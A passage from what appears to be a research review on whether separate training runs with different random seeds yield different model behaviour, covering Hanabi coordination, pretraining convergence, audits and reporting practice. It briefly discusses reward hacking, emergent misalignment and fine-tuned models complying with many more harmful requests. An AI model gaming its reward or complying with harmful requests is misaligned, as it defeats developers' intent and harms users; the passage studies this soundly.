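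Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring values. They compared the political leanings of models after five post-training methods, three of which included reinforcement learning, and found only small differences across three seeds. This is consistent with each combination of method and opinion mixture leading to a single outcome. However, every run began with training on a set of given answers, which may have left little room for chance differences later, and a less common outcome could easily fail to appear in only three seeds.

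Liu and colleagues also found that a leaning carried over, but more weakly, to questions that the training data had not covered. As one group's share of the opinions in the data rose from 30 to 70 per cent, the answers to new questions moved towards that group, and beyond this range they levelled off. Two models can therefore differ clearly on familiar questions but answer new ones similarly.

There seems to be less evidence about reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend. How often it differs between otherwise identical runs is largely unmeasured. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studied ways to prevent reward hacking, but mostly with one seed per setting and much shorter runs than the original experiment. In some of those runs, the agents may have avoided reward hacking only because they had not learned to do anything well.

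### Partners from different runs

The clearest examples of reinforcement learning runs that settle on incompatible behaviours come from cooperative games. Researchers train agents in pairs, then match an agent from one run with an agent from another. The rules stay the same, but the unfamiliar partner puts each agent in a new situation.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, began with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, and 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Over 30 seeds, agents trained together learned to earn the full point, but failed when paired with agents from other runs. If each run settles on one of the nine levers at random, two runs match about one time in nine.

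They found a similar failure in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must rely on hints. Twelve models, three seeds for each of four network designs, averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their usual partners but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one of these pairs, an agent used a hint about a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

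The networks also differed in design, so chance was not the only cause. An agent from earlier work scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their seeds. The researchers had picked that agent for how well it played with others, so a typical agent would probably have scored lower. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) provides a cleaner test. It used a tiny version of Hanabi and compared 30 runs that differed only in their random starting points. The game had two possible conventions, and agents that had learned different ones could not cooperate.

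Such failures are avoidable. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so a code that depends on particular colours no longer works. It raised the average score when agents from different runs played together from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), three separately trained agents played about as well with one another as with copies of themselves after the researchers changed how the agents represented the game.

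Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, asked whether agents differ more when separate teams write the training code. They applied other-play to the game Yokai in 22 versions of the code, with eight seeds each. Half of the versions produced agents that played too poorly to include. Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, so changing the code made no measurable difference beyond changing the seed.

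The result is relevant to Hebbar and Hubinger's worry that a laboratory might copy a safe recipe imperfectly and get a model with different values. In Yokai, a change to the code either spoiled the agents' performance or left them about as compatible as before. But the result covers only one game and one method, and that method is designed to make separately trained agents compatible.

These experiments fit well with the theoretical prediction that coordination games have several stable outcomes. But the Hanabi agents are all trying to win the same game, and the runs differ only in the conventions the agents use to communicate. The experiments therefore show that chance can lock in different conventions, but not that it can lock in different aims.

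### Training on fixed data

Supervised runs can also diverge, even though the model's behaviour doesn't determine its training data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, by measuring the KL divergence between their next-token predictions.

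For about the first 16 steps, all the models predicted every token with nearly equal probability. By step 256 they had learned how common each token is, and their predictions had become very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context, and their predictions diverged sharply even as each model's predictions kept improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

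Agreement between runs also depended on the kind of word. Runs converged for common words and grammatical words such as "the", but for rare words they ended further apart than they started. The larger models therefore seem to be approaching a shared solution, at least for the most predictable parts of language. Fehlauer and colleagues did not measure values, so it is unclear whether the same is true of them.

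*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that near the model size at which an ability first appears, only some seeds produce models that have it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten starting points at each of five model sizes and found that such abilities appear suddenly, at random times during training. Larger models are more likely to acquire them. The difference between seeds may therefore reflect timing, since a model that lacks an ability might acquire it with more training.

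A reproducible score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reproducible disposition. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, using three seeds, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on a set of Greek problems. The weakest run gave its answer in the wrong format 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the others. But all three runs learned the intended habit and did practically all their reasoning in Greek.

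Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, though how much less varies between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination. In every case, the fine-tuned models complied with many more harmful requests than the original model. In the most extreme comparison, the model fulfilled 73 per cent of requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another.

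In *emergent misalignment*, training on narrowly bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a better-aligned solution that fits the same data. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, which might have moved the model into a different solution. No run was much better aligned than another that had learned the training examples equally well. They note that there could be just one solution, or several that are equally bad. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

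Minor features of the data may matter more than the schedule. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers removed a superficial difference between the datasets but kept the meaning, the model could again be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Such easy reversals are hard to reconcile with lock-in.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the largest of these comparisons, tested 104 combinations of models and datasets. It did not run several seeds for each because that would have cost too much. Its error bars therefore leave out most of the variation between training runs, so it cannot show how much chance matters.

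### Separating training from luck in the test

Two runs can score differently on a test even if they have learned the same thing. If a model behaves well 80 per cent of the time and the test has 100 independent questions, its score has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The scores of two identical models would then differ by 8 points or more about one time in six.

If researchers test each trained model m times, the variance they observe between runs is

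σ²_training + σ²_test/m,

where σ²_test is the variance between repeated tests of one model. They can estimate σ²_test from the repeats and subtract its share. More tests reduce the luck in the measurement, but only more training runs give a better estimate of the variation in training.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) repeated tests of robot arms that learn by imitating people. In twelve cases, the researchers tested the same trained model twice on the same ten placements of an object. The number of successes differed by 2 out of 10 on average. Of the 120 placements, 40 changed from success to failure or the reverse, close to the 44 expected if every attempt were an independent draw.

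The results varied for different reasons depending on the learning method. One method showed no detectable difference between training runs, so anyone who simply compared scores would have mistaken luck for a difference in learning. With another, the seed affected whether the arm started to move at all. A third gave unusually variable results, both between seeds and between repeated tests of the same model.

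The 9-point gap that Fraser and colleagues found is also partly due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at random. With 440 requests, the highest and lowest scores from five tests of one unchanged model would differ by at most about 5 points on average. Training probably contributed to the gap, but this was the widest of many comparisons, so its size may be misleading. The training runs still differed when the models always gave their most likely answer, which removes the chance variation from sampling.

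### What an audit of one model says about its recipe

Reproducibility matters when a developer retrains a model for an update, or when another laboratory follows the same training recipe. Each new run may settle on a different disposition, so each new model needs its own audit. If the developer releases the same model it audited, every copy has the audited weights, and the recipe doesn't need to be reproducible.

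How far a developer can trust a model that passes an audit also depends on how often the training recipe produces bad models. Suppose an audit passes every good model and catches 90 per cent of bad ones. A model that passes still has a 9 per cent chance of being bad if half of all runs produce a bad model, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance if 5 per cent of runs do. The same reasoning applies when a developer retrains with new seeds until a model passes, so the failed attempts are important evidence about the one that passed.

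Few developers can afford 14 full training runs of a large model. They could repeat only the reinforcement learning stage from a shared checkpoint, as *MLToolBench* did, though this misses variation from earlier stages. They could also train many small models, but these may be a poor guide to large ones. In the pretraining runs of Fehlauer and colleagues, larger models became more alike, while the smallest did not.

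Researchers could test lock-in more directly by copying a half-trained model several times and continuing to train each copy with a new seed. If the copies all end up with the same disposition while separate full runs end up with different ones, the disposition was set during the first half of training. Repeating this from earlier checkpoints would show roughly when it was set.

### What to publish

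Researchers should report the result of every run, including those that failed, because individual results are more informative than an average. If Corazza and colleagues had reported only that their Q-learners reached the cure in 42 per cent of episodes, readers could not have known that some runs almost never reached it. Researchers should also report what varied between runs, such as the initial weights, the order of the data or the sampled actions, and how much the results differ when one model is tested repeatedly.

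The choice of checkpoint can also change the result. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) show that policies can improve and deteriorate repeatedly within one run. Some researchers report the final policy and others the best of those they tested, and either can be considerably worse than the best policy the run produced. If one laboratory publishes its final models and another its best ones, their runs may look different even if the training was the same. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend choosing the policy by a separate validation test with a fixed budget. Researchers studying values should settle the rule before they look at the models' dispositions.

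Comparing eight runs with one another gives 28 pairs, but each run appears in seven of them, so one unusual run affects a quarter of the results. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each run in only one pair when they calculate the uncertainty, which leaves four independent pairs.

Publishing the seed may not be enough for others to recreate a model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* warns that the standard training software it uses can give different results even when the seed is fixed. Publishing the final weights of several runs avoids this problem and lets other researchers test the models in situations the developers did not think to try.
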